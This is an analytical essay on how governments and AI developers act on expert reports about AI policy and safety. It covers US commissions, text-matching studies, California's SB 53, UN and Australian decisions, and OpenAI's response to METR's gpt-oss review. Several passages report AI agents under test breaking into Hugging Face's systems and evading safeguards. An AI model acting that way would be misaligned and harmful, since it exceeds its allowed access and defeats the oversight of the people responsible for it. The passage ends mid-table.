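The final report, in March 2021, contained more than 100 recommendations, over 50 of them within the remit of the House Armed Services Committee. *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021) called the recommendations "interlocking and mutually reinforcing actions that work best when taken together". John Lehman had made the same argument for the 9/11 Commission. But the commissioners had again supplied draft laws and executive orders, so Congress could still adopt individual recommendations.

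The commissioners' main proposals included raising non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, creating a technology council led by the vice president, and founding an academy to train digital experts for government. They also wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Most of the report was about competing with China, so its uptake is a poor guide to how Congress treats advice to restrain AI developers.

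The defense act for 2022 contained a much smaller measure that Senator Rob Portman traced to the commission, according to the Potomac Officers Club. It appears to be the provision on data repositories. Stanford HAI says this provision let the defense secretary study whether to make military data available to companies for developing AI. The department had 270 days to recommend whether to go ahead with a pilot. Congress also created a commission on biotechnology with duties that mirrored those of the AI commission. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took that as a sign of success and wrote that many of the AI commission's recommendations "are now law" (CNAS, 2021).

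There seems to be no official count of how many of the final report's recommendations became law or policy, so the forecast of "about half" remains untested for the report as a whole. The forecast would also be easy to meet if "some government action" included studies like the one on data repositories.

Congress did, however, require the Pentagon to answer the commission's recommendations one by one. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, required the defense secretary to report to the congressional defense committees each year for two years on every recommendation concerning the department. The report had to give a plan, a timeline and any extra money or legal powers needed for each recommendation the secretary intended to implement, and a justification for each one the secretary judged inadvisable or infeasible.

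A third option covered recommendations that the department believed it was already carrying out through other work, which also required an analysis and a justification. British departments can earn Caygill's top score by claiming that they already do what a committee asks. The American rule made it harder to use that claim as an easy way to accept a recommendation. The secretary also had to brief the committees at least once a year on progress and on the funding for each activity.

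The rule allowed the Pentagon to take up the report selectively, since the defence secretary could refuse any recommendation if the secretary gave reasons. It required reports to the committees, but not to the public. The rule did not cover recommendations addressed to the White House, civilian agencies or Congress itself, including the proposals for the technology council and civilian research spending. For federal use of AI more generally, the defence act for 2023 required only that the White House budget office consider the commission's work when drawing up its own recommendations, according to Stanford HAI.

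## Tracing copied text and experiments with officials

Counts of adopted recommendations are sometimes missing, and those that exist often rely on governments' own data. Researchers can avoid both problems by checking which passages a law shares with an earlier text or which studies a policy paper cites. Other researchers have tracked whether officials who received a single research finding acted on it.

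### How a program finds shared passages

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2015), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, adapted a method that geneticists use to compare sequences to find out where the provisions of the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, came from. They collected every version of the 11,081 bills introduced in the Congress that passed it and split them into 119,704 sections. There were 7.2 billion possible pairs of sections, so their program first kept only pairs with at least five runs of ten words in common, a test that a single stretch of 14 identical words can meet. About 1.6 million pairs remained.

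For each pair of texts, the program starts from a shared run of ten words and extends the match character by character. It adds 2 points for each character that matches and subtracts 1 for each that differs. If one text has words that the other lacks, the program subtracts 5 points plus half a point per character in the gap. An added phrase of 20 characters therefore reduces the score by 15 points, which eight matching characters make up. This tolerance matters because legislators often make small changes to text they borrow.

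Wilkerson and colleagues judged 3,400 matches by hand to decide what score counts as a shared idea, and set the threshold at 1,046. Two identical passages reach that score when each is 523 characters long, or roughly 90 words.

Bills also share standard wording, or boilerplate, such as clauses that authorise spending, require reports or set up commissions. The program ignored ten-word runs that occurred more than 100 times, and the team trained a second program on the hand-labelled examples to recognise other boilerplate. In tests, the combined method found 97% of the pairs the human judges thought shared an idea, but only 65% of the pairs it flagged were correct. Most of the false matches were boilerplate, so the team labelled another 2,000 examples to improve the filter before running the main analysis.

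Of the act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills (the article's closing discussion gives 232 bills). Only four of those bills became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of the earlier bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the act.

### What long matches show, and what they miss

Two people who write a rule on the same subject independently are very unlikely to produce the same 90 words. A long match therefore suggests that someone copied a whole passage, with its definitions and exceptions, instead of adapting the general idea. To tell whether they copied the whole document, a researcher needs to know what share of it reappears in the later text. Wilkerson and colleagues mostly measured the share of the act that matches earlier text instead. Their results suggest that Congress assembled much of the act from pieces of many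 bills.

Close copies can still differ in ways that matter. The section of the act that gives employees time to express breast milk at work closely matches a Senate bill that never left committee. But the bill told employers only to make reasonable efforts to provide a private place, while the act required them to provide one. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) used text similarity to sort changes between proposed and final rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency into editorial and substantive ones. When Fan and Yao checked the labels by hand without seeing the program's answers, they found that it could not reliably tell the two apart.

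Paraphrase causes the opposite error. A borrower who changes every tenth word leaves no run of ten words intact, so the program would never score the pair even though 90% of the wording matches. Wilkerson and colleagues found that starting from runs of five words made no difference to their tests, which suggests that members of Congress rarely reword borrowed text that thoroughly. Officials working from an expert report have to rewrite more. A recommendation to fund a research institute is much shorter than 90 words, and a budget that pays for the institute need not repeat any of the recommendation's wording. Text matching would miss that acceptance, but coded official replies would record it.

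The method suits reports that come with draft laws, as the American AI commission's did. A search of later defence acts might find the commission's clauses. But Congress met some of the commission's requests by creating a task force and a steering committee, and a boilerplate filter tends to remove clauses that create such bodies. The filter would have to change before the method could score the commission.

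Wilkerson and colleagues suggested using text matching to connect laws with model bills, the ready-made drafts that interest groups offer to legislators. *Text as Policy* uses a similar algorithm to compare bills in US state legislatures with one another. If bills in two states match, both may have copied a model bill, or one may have copied the other. Researchers need the model text to tell which happened. *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a dissertation at Duke University, traces ideas from congressional hearings into bills, which is closer to tracing expert advice.

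*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) does include the outside group's text, a template for school guidance published by the nonprofit TeachAI. The study covers 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming used the template word for word, while West Virginia and Utah adapted it. The researchers counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases. These overlap, so a copied passage of 100 words adds 91 to the count. The total therefore reflects the amount of copied text more than the number of passages, and it doesn't show what share of the template each state took.

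They also searched for sentences with nearly the same meaning, using a program that converts each sentence into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It found 88 shared sentences with a similarity of at least 0.98 out of 1. That strict cut-off mostly catches near-copies. A lower one would catch more paraphrases, but also more sentences that resemble each other by chance.

### Citations in policy documents

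Citation tracking can detect borrowing even when the text has been paraphrased, provided the writer cites the source. The largest tool is Overton, a searchable index of policy documents that opened in 2019 and records the research and other policy documents that each one cites. Researchers use these citation counts to measure how much attention a study has had from policymakers, "or at least from authors of policy documents", as *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) puts it.

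Attention often falls well short of uptake. Memon and colleagues found 61 citations from one state's school guidance to another state's work. In 53 of these, the state had only listed the other's work in a footnote, a bibliography or a set of resources. In the other eight, it had acknowledged taking something specific, such as a model for how students should use AI. Counting all 61 as uptake would overstate it more than sevenfold. (The first author had helped to write the guidance of Washington state, one of the most cited.)

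Officials also cite advice they reject. US agencies must consider public comments on proposed rules, and Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules found that about two-thirds of their citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, is that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

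Tran and colleagues also report a finding by Alexander Furnas and others that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cite largely different research. Only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. A citation may therefore show that a writer looked for support for a decision already made.

In their own study, Tran and colleagues extracted the citations from 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. University comments cited research articles about eight times as often as business comments of equal length. Just 38 organisations accounted for 55% of the citations that commenters made to their own organisations' work. About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, so a tracker limited to journals would miss much of the evidence on AI. The study can't show whether any of this evidence changed a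 decision, because many of the consultations have not led to a regulation.

### Comparing submissions with the US AI Action Plan

The US AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, offered the best opportunity to trace advice on AI policy. The government had asked the public what the plan should contain, and NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses. At least two studies have compared the responses with the plan, but neither matched the two recommendation by recommendation.

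The closest thing to a usable list of recommendations is the database described in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by IFP, a think tank. IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the submissions of 721 organisations, an average of nearly seven each. It published the database in April 2025, three months before the administration's AI Action Plan, so the database doesn't show which recommendations were adopted. Anyone who checked each one against the plan could calculate a clustering coefficient for the submissions, though many of them are lobbying documents rather than expert reports. No published study seems to have done this.

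For *AI in every home*, the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy, compared the plan by hand with 755 submissions from organisations. It sorted the plan's actions into those that matched common requests and those that seemed to come from the administration itself. The plan took up requests for AI education, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. Only a few of the organisations had shown interest in its campaign against "woke AI". It left out three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails on high-risk uses.

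The plan's omissions are hard to interpret. IFP found that around 95% of submissions from individuals concerned copyright. The plan doesn't mention copyright, but President Trump gave a view on it in the speech that launched the plan, so a text comparison would miss the government's position. The plan also generally avoided legislative proposals, which may partly explain why it doesn't propose a privacy law. On safety, the plan supported research into how AI systems work and testing of their reliability, but left out binding rules. This resembles the British pattern, in which small requests are adopted more often than large ones, but the IAPP gives no counts to test it with.

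In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) used topic modelling, in which a program groups words that tend to appear together, to compare the plan with submissions from individuals, academics, companies and others. They concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals worried more about AI's effect on their lives, which the plan gave less space.

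Topic modelling identifies what a document discusses, not what it recommends. IFP's database contains 194 recommendations on export controls. Most were for stronger or more effective controls, but many emphasized reducing the burden on American companies. A topic model could easily group both kinds together, so that a plan that tightened controls would appear to reflect all of them.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* lists proposals in the plan that closely match the company's own recommendations, including easier federal purchasing of AI. IFP's database has 476 recommendations on government purchasing, many of them for simpler procedures. Anthropic may have influenced the plan, but so many organisations wanted similar things that a match with one submission is weak evidence of its influence.

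### Trials that cities ran themselves

Field studies of officials can give better evidence about causes because researchers know what information the officials had. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities had run with a national nudge unit, a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with the public. Officials had helped to produce this evidence in their own cities, so they had little reason to object that it came from somewhere too different.

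The cities adopted the tested change in about 20 of the 73 cases (27%). The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. Collins (2024) points out in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* that cities adopted 25% of the changes whose estimated effect was negative. The best predictor by far was whether the trial had altered a communication the city already sent or introduced a new one, and cities were much more likely to keep a change to an existing communication.

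The 2022 working paper by DellaVigna, Kim and Linos reports the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. The researchers therefore favour organisational inertia over the cost of new letters as the explanation. A city that already sends a message every year can easily keep the new wording, while a new message needs someone to take it on. Researchers and practitioners whom the team asked to predict the results overestimated how far cities would follow the evidence.

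Cities were not randomly assigned to existing or new communications, so the two kinds of trial may differ in other ways. The sample is also small. If half the trials had strong results and half had weak ones, adoption rates would have to differ by about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Good results may therefore still help somewhat, though the study rules out that cities reliably adopt what works.

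### Telling Brazilian mayors about research

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, and they changed their beliefs after learning them. They valued studies with larger samples more, but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. Mayors evidently care about some aspects of quality, though not necessarily about whether a result will apply locally.

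In the other experiment, the researchers invited mayors to an information session at the annual convention of a national association of municipalities. Speakers presented research on letters reminding people to pay their taxes, a simple, effective policy, and officials left with a printed summary. The session raised the probability that a municipality used such letters by 10 percentage points, which Columbia Business School describes as a 33% increase, measured 15 to 24 months later. These figures imply a rise from about 30% to about 40%, so most municipalities still did not use the letters after hearing the evidence.

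The Brazilian mayors seem more responsive to evidence than the American cities, but the two studies measured different things. Hjort and colleagues found that hearing about an effective policy sometimes leads mayors to use it. They did not vary the strength of the evidence for the letters, so their experiment can't show whether weaker evidence would have persuaded fewer mayors. DellaVigna and colleagues studied officials who already had the results, and whose main obstacle was fitting the change into existing routines.

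This suggests that departments will take up long reports selectively. If they mostly adopt what fits into work they already do, they will accept recommendations that adjust an existing form or programme and leave those that need a new office, even when the evidence for both is equally good. But a letter to taxpayers involves one department and little political risk, unlike a long report that follows a scandal.

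Neither study can show how governments handle a report with many recommendations, because each trial or briefing concerned a single policy. The 73 American trials came from 67 departments, according to the team's policy brief, also called *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), so few departments had even two decisions to compare. A direct test would give some officials ten recommendations in one report and others the same ten separately, at different times, then check whether the first group was more likely to adopt all or none of them.

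## What governments did with AI safety reports

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared survey of the science on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the project. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), was the work of 96 experts and came out in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed in October with an update on new capabilities, and Bengio and colleagues added one on safeguards in November. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026.

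The report makes no policy recommendations, by design. Its writers had full discretion over the content, and government-nominated advisers gave only technical feedback on the 2026 edition. It also carries a disclaimer that its findings don't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported the work. A government could therefore back the project without endorsing its findings.

### Uptake without recommendations

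The report makes no recommendations for governments to accept or reject, so uptake has to be defined more loosely. Governments can endorse the report by nominating an adviser, writing a foreword or signing a statement of support. Officials can cite it, and drafters can rely on its findings when they write a law. This last use matters most and is the hardest to detect. The finding that outsiders can't easily verify companies' safety commitments could lead one government to require audits, another to fund a testing institute and a third to wait for better evidence.

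Endorsements are the easiest form of uptake to count. The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists 30 countries that nominated advisers, including the United States and China. The 2026 edition lists 29, all of the earlier countries except the United States. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed that the US had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to back the final version. The Commerce Department, which had supplied the American adviser in 2025, gave no explanation.

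At the AI summit in New Delhi later that month, the White House official Michael Kratsios said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", ThePrint reported. Yet the United States endorsed the summit's declaration, and Brookings (2026) infers from this that Washington may support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation. The International AI Safety Report is also nonbinding, so opposition to binding rules can't fully explain the refusal. A wider retreat from international projects or disagreement with the report's findings could explain it.

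Governments did not always act on reports that their ministers had praised. Clara Chappaz of France and Peter Kyle of Britain called the 2025 edition a "landmark report" in their joint foreword. Two weeks after it came out, France hosted an AI summit in Paris. The final declaration included no substantial commitments on AI safety, according to the European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit*. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, accuses the French organisers of sidelining the report's scientists. Britain refused to sign the declaration, partly because the government thought it didn't sufficiently address national security, so that refusal doesn't count as a rejection of the report.

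The policy database Digital Policy Alert lists the report as if it were a regulation. Its entry, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology adopted International Artificial Intelligence safety report*, gives the event of 29 January 2025 the status "adopted" and the category "design requirement", although the description notes that the report recommends no specific policies. The department had published the report, which the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page classifies as an "Independent report". A researcher who counted the database's "adopted" entries would therefore mistake the report for a British rule on AI design.

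No published study seems to have traced the report's findings into laws or standards. Such a study would be complicated because Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and now co-chairs a UN scientific panel, so any ideas from the report in those bodies' documents may have come from him directly. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the second edition, Bengio said it was up to policymakers to respond to the gap between AI progress and risk management.

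### From California's report to SB 53

California offers a closer comparison, because it enacted a law on AI within four months of an expert report on the subject. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and hire outside auditors, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Newsom then asked academics for advice, and a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Newsom signed a new law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

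The working group offered principles instead of numbered recommendations and took no position on any bill, so the comparison has to go topic by topic.

| Topic | Working group, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclose training data, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release | Large developers publish a safety framework, and developers report on each new frontier model. Little on training data or later effects |
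| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and good-faith reports of risks that break no law | Covers employees who assess or manage critical safety risks, including some dangers that break no law. No new protection for contractors |
| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users | Developers report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and members of the public may also report |
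| Outside assessment | Encourage it, and shield good-faith researchers from legal action | Developers describe any use of outside assessors. No duty to use them, and no shield |
| Thresholds | Combine computing power with other measures, avoid generic tests of company size, and allow for updates | 10²⁶ operations of training computation, plus yearly revenue above $500 million for the heaviest duties. Officials recommend updates each year |

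The law follows the report most closely on incident reporting, where legislators kept the mix of mandatory and voluntary reports. Developers must tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On transparency, legislators adopted the parts about safety and security but left out training data, though a 2024 California law already required developers to publish summaries of it.

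Legislators weakened outside assessment more than any other recommendation. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Legislators removed that duty before the final vote, so a company can now meet the law by stating how far outsiders were involved, even if they were not involved at all. Uptake on thresholds was mixed. The working group had doubts about generic tests of company size, but legislators used revenue to spare small firms the costlier duties.

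If the legislators' responses on the five topics were scored as replies to the working group, roughly one would be a full acceptance and four would be partial, with no outright refusal. Uptake was therefore selective within topics. A strict coder would count outside assessment as a rejection, because the working group wanted the state to encourage it and legislators settled for disclosure.

The dates are some evidence that the working group influenced SB 53. Scott Wiener, the senator behind both bills, added the transparency and incident-reporting duties in July 2025, shortly after the final report, and presented them as following its advice. The bill already had whistleblower protections before the working group published its first draft in March. However, SB 1047 had already contained safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections, so Wiener didn't need the working group for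 the ideas.

The report may have mattered more to Newsom. When he vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds the revenue test, so it hardly addresses that objection. The larger change was a lighter burden on companies, because SB 53 dropped SB 1047's compulsory audits, its requirement that companies be able to shut models down, and its provision for lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Advice from respected academics that centred on transparency gave Newsom a reason to sign the lighter bill. This fits Tama's theory that commissions supply politicians with a position they can agree on, though Newsom might have signed it anyway.

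The three leaders of the group welcomed the law as a move towards their principle of "trust but verify". Given what happened to the audits, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and a common complaint was that companies would face a patchwork of state rules. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that New York now has a comparable law and that legislators in seven other states have introduced bills with significant similarities.

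### The UN advisory body

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 people from government, companies and universities to the High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, made seven main recommendations. Within days, the UN's member states took up several of them in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and in August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution creating a scientific panel and a policy dialogue.

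| Recommendation, September 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Independent scientific panel on AI | Created, with 40 members and a yearly report |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Created, but yearly |
| Exchange for AI standards | International standards bodies launched a shared database |
| Network to build skills and capacity | Support for partnerships in the Compact |
| Global fund for AI | Guterres sought $3 billion in voluntary money |
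| Framework for AI training data | Passed to a UN working group on data governance in general |
| AI office in the UN secretariat | A new office covers all digital technology |

A strict coder would count only the panel as fully adopted, while a lenient one would also count the dialogue. The lenient count, two out of seven, is 29%, close to Tama's 31% for the key recommendations of agenda commissions, but seven recommendations are too few for the match to mean much. If each recommendation independently had a 31% chance of full adoption, a body that made seven would have two or more fully adopted about 69% of the time.

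The two proposals that succeeded were also the furthest along before the experts wrote their report. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, traces both to the Secretary-General's digital roadmap of 2020. They cost little and impose no duties on member states or companies, whereas the global fund needs large voluntary contributions and the data framework would affect commercial interests in many countries.

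AEI predicted that the new bodies would struggle to respond to sudden events because they relied on consensus, that the UN could not enforce anything, and that their funding would depend on member states, especially the United States. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members over US objections.

The panel has moved faster than AEI feared. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that the panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. According to The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the panel warned that AI was advancing faster than scientific understanding and public oversight. A fuller report is due in 2027.

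In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel published an assessment of the breach on 21 September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the assessment found that stopping one incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable agents. The advisory body had wanted the panel to issue ad hoc reports on new risks, and this one came about two months after the breach. It would be much harder for governments to act together on such a report, which was what AEI doubted most.

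In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University question whether the panel is independent enough to have the authority its creators intended. They point out that governments appoint its members and that its reports follow the political calendar of the Global Dialogue. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, though Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. They also object that the panel was supposed to record scientific disagreement but presented a smoothed-over consensus, with a note that no member endorses every point.

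If governments influence what an expert panel writes, their endorsement of its report is weaker evidence that they listen to experts. The same applies to the British AI action plan.

### Australia drops mandatory guardrails

In early 2024 Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, appointed a Temporary AI Expert Group to advise on rules for high-risk uses of AI. That September the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and general-purpose models, including testing, human oversight and records that outsiders could check. The group's advice reached the public mainly through the government's proposal paper, so people outside government cannot compare what the experts recommended with what ministers proposed.

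Tim Ayres replaced Husic after the election of May 2025. The government's National AI Plan, published on 2 December 2025, contained no mandatory guardrails. Ministers chose to rely on existing laws and sector regulators, and to fund an AI Safety Institute with A$29.9 million. A week before the plan came out, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources had put online a summary of Bengio and colleagues' update on safeguards. *Second key update* (2025), the department's summary, lists as a key finding that companies had mixed records in implementing their safety frameworks and that outsiders had difficulty verifying the commitments.

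That finding supports compulsory checks, but the department was only summarising the evidence, and Bengio and colleagues had carefully avoided saying what governments should do. Ministers could also read the same page as a case for the safety institute they had just announced, so the timing does not show that they ignored the evidence.

Ministers also had conflicting expert advice. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, urged them to pause the mandatory guardrails until they had finished checking existing laws for gaps. The government followed that advice and set aside the guardrails, which another expert body had helped to shape. Whether the decision counts as accepting or refusing expert advice depends on which body's advice is considered.

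Australian specialists had also contributed to the international evidence. Bengio lists the Temporary AI Expert Group among the reviewers of the 2025 edition, and Bronwyn Fox of the University of New South Wales sat on the report's advisory panel. Their participation did not commit the Australian government to any domestic policy.

In September 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese signed an international appeal for, among other things, mandatory testing of AI models before release. An AI Kill Switch and Data Centre Control Bill was also introduced in Australia that month, and *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026) lists it among the month's main events. These events show why a verdict from December 2025 may not last, although neither restores the guardrails.

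### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The appeal that Albanese signed came from President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the text and lists its 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. They ask companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

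The Call names no expert report, but its signatories refer to recent cases of AI systems evading safeguards and entering real-world systems, and to warnings from "leading scientists and executives". Støre told Norwegian media that the initiative responded to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* links the demand for independent evaluation to a suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

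The UN panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach on the same day as the Call. Some signatories may have seen a draft, but the Call doesn't refer to it. The proposed institution doesn't come from the UN's earlier advice either. In 2024 the advisory body considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one yet, though its members wrote that states might need a stronger institution if the risks grew. The leaders went further than the advisory body had, after a summer of incidents that seemed to meet its condition.

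Only half of the 20 countries that signed had nominated advisers for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Finland and Norway, which led the initiative, had not, although Finland was indirectly represented through the EU. About a third of the 29 nominating countries signed, compared with about 6% of all other UN members. That difference could reflect wealth and diplomatic ties as easily as anything the countries learned from the report.

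Buza and Yönt Gökcen, who write for the database that listed the International AI Safety Report as "adopted", also describe the Call as adopted, which is again generous. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the Call is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, told reporters that a global agreement would take years. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could hold companies liable under existing laws.

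France signed a follow-up in Paris on 9 November, together with five countries that had signed the Call, ten companies and several civil society groups. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits the Call, a UN Security Council meeting and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024. It does not credit the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's brief. Yet Bengio signed for LawZero, a safety research organisation, and the signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Experts can evidently influence a declaration by taking part in it, and a search for citations would miss that influence.

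### Does safety advice fare differently?

These cases don't suggest that governments treat safety advice worse than other advice. In the UN report, the items closest to safety did better than the fund and the data framework, which had more to do with development. California turned most of its experts' topics into law in some form. Australia's refusal concerned rules for business, and governments also refuse costly rules and taxes unrelated to safety, as New Zealand did with its tax group's proposal on capital gains.

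Four cases are too few to settle the question, though. Suppose governments fully adopt 31% of key recommendations in general and half that share of those on AI safety. A study would need about 110 independent decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap. With ten recommendations per report and a clustering coefficient of 0.45, as in the eight British inquiries, it would need about 570 decisions, or 57 reports, in each group. So few governments have commissioned reports on AI safety that a comparison of this size will be impossible for years.

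The burden on companies explains more of the pattern within each case. California kept disclosure and dropped audits. Australia funded an institute and shelved binding rules for companies, and Britain funded its AI institute and let the promised legislation lapse. Companies also have a direct reason to lobby against rules they object to, whereas public funding for a research institute harms no company in particular.

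Whether a rule is binding is hard to separate from its cost, since binding rules are usually the ones that cost companies money. SB 53 shows that binding advice can pass if the burden is light. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. Nonbinding documents can still fail to win support, as when the United States refused to back the 2026 report.

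The cases fit at least as well with the explanation that advice is taken up when the person who commissioned it is still in office. Newsom commissioned the Californian report and signed the law. Guterres appointed the UN body and remained in post to promote its proposals, though the member states made the decision. In Australia a new minister dropped the guardrails that a predecessor had proposed, and in the United States a new administration withdrew its predecessor's support. With two successes and two refusals, this pattern would appear by chance one time in six, and a different choice of cases might not show it.

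None of the reports written before the summer of 2026 followed a crisis. Within about three months of that summer's breaches, 20 countries had signed the Call and British ministers had promised amendments to a cybersecurity bill. The February report by Bengio and colleagues had included a section on loss of control, but few governments acted on the subject until there was an incident. Similarly, the US government did little about a commission's warning in early 2001 of an attack on American soil until one happened. On Tama's evidence, reports commissioned after the Hugging Face breach should have more influence than those commissioned before it.

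The time allowed for follow-up also affects the comparison. Tama's two-year window closed for the UN advisory body only in September 2026 and will close for California's working group in June 2027. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there is less than a year of evidence on whether companies comply and whether the state uses the incident reports it receives.

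## How AI companies answer outside reviewers

Even under SB 53, AI companies decide whether to invite outside reviewers and what to do with their advice. OpenAI published an itemised answer to its reviewers before the law existed. The answer concerned gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models released in August 2025, which anyone can download and modify. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had reviewed part of the safety testing, and METR and OpenAI each published an account of what OpenAI did with the advice.

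### The gpt-oss review

People who download an open-weight model can train it further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. OpenAI therefore tried this on the larger model before release, training it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. After testing the retrained model, OpenAI concluded that it did not reach the level of danger that the company classes as "High" under its safety policy.

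OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major AI companies could have repeated the experiments. The reviewers read an early draft of the research paper and details of the training data, and questioned the researchers. METR then made 17 recommendations, marked six as urgent, and later graded the result.

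| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Extra evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations (safeguards) | 1 | 0 | None were urgent |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

According to METR, OpenAI counted nine recommendations as implemented, while METR counted eight. The extra item is probably METR's urgent request for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists "clarified the preparedness criteria" among the recommendations the company implemented. METR graded the request as only partly addressed. OpenAI had explained why it used a particular biology test, but it had not published the scores that a model would have to reach. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI replied that it had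 "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them.

The model card's section on outside feedback combines the three reviewers' recommendations and gives no separate figure for METR. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. These totals are hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other two reviewers made only five, but they would have to have made six of the urgent ones. Either the reviewers' lists overlapped or OpenAI divided the recommendations differently.

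Most of the changes that OpenAI lists improved the testing or the way the company reported it. It replaced an out-of-date test, added one built from unpublished material, stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and separated cases where the model refused to answer from cases where it failed. It also gives reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for not adopting it |
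|---|---|
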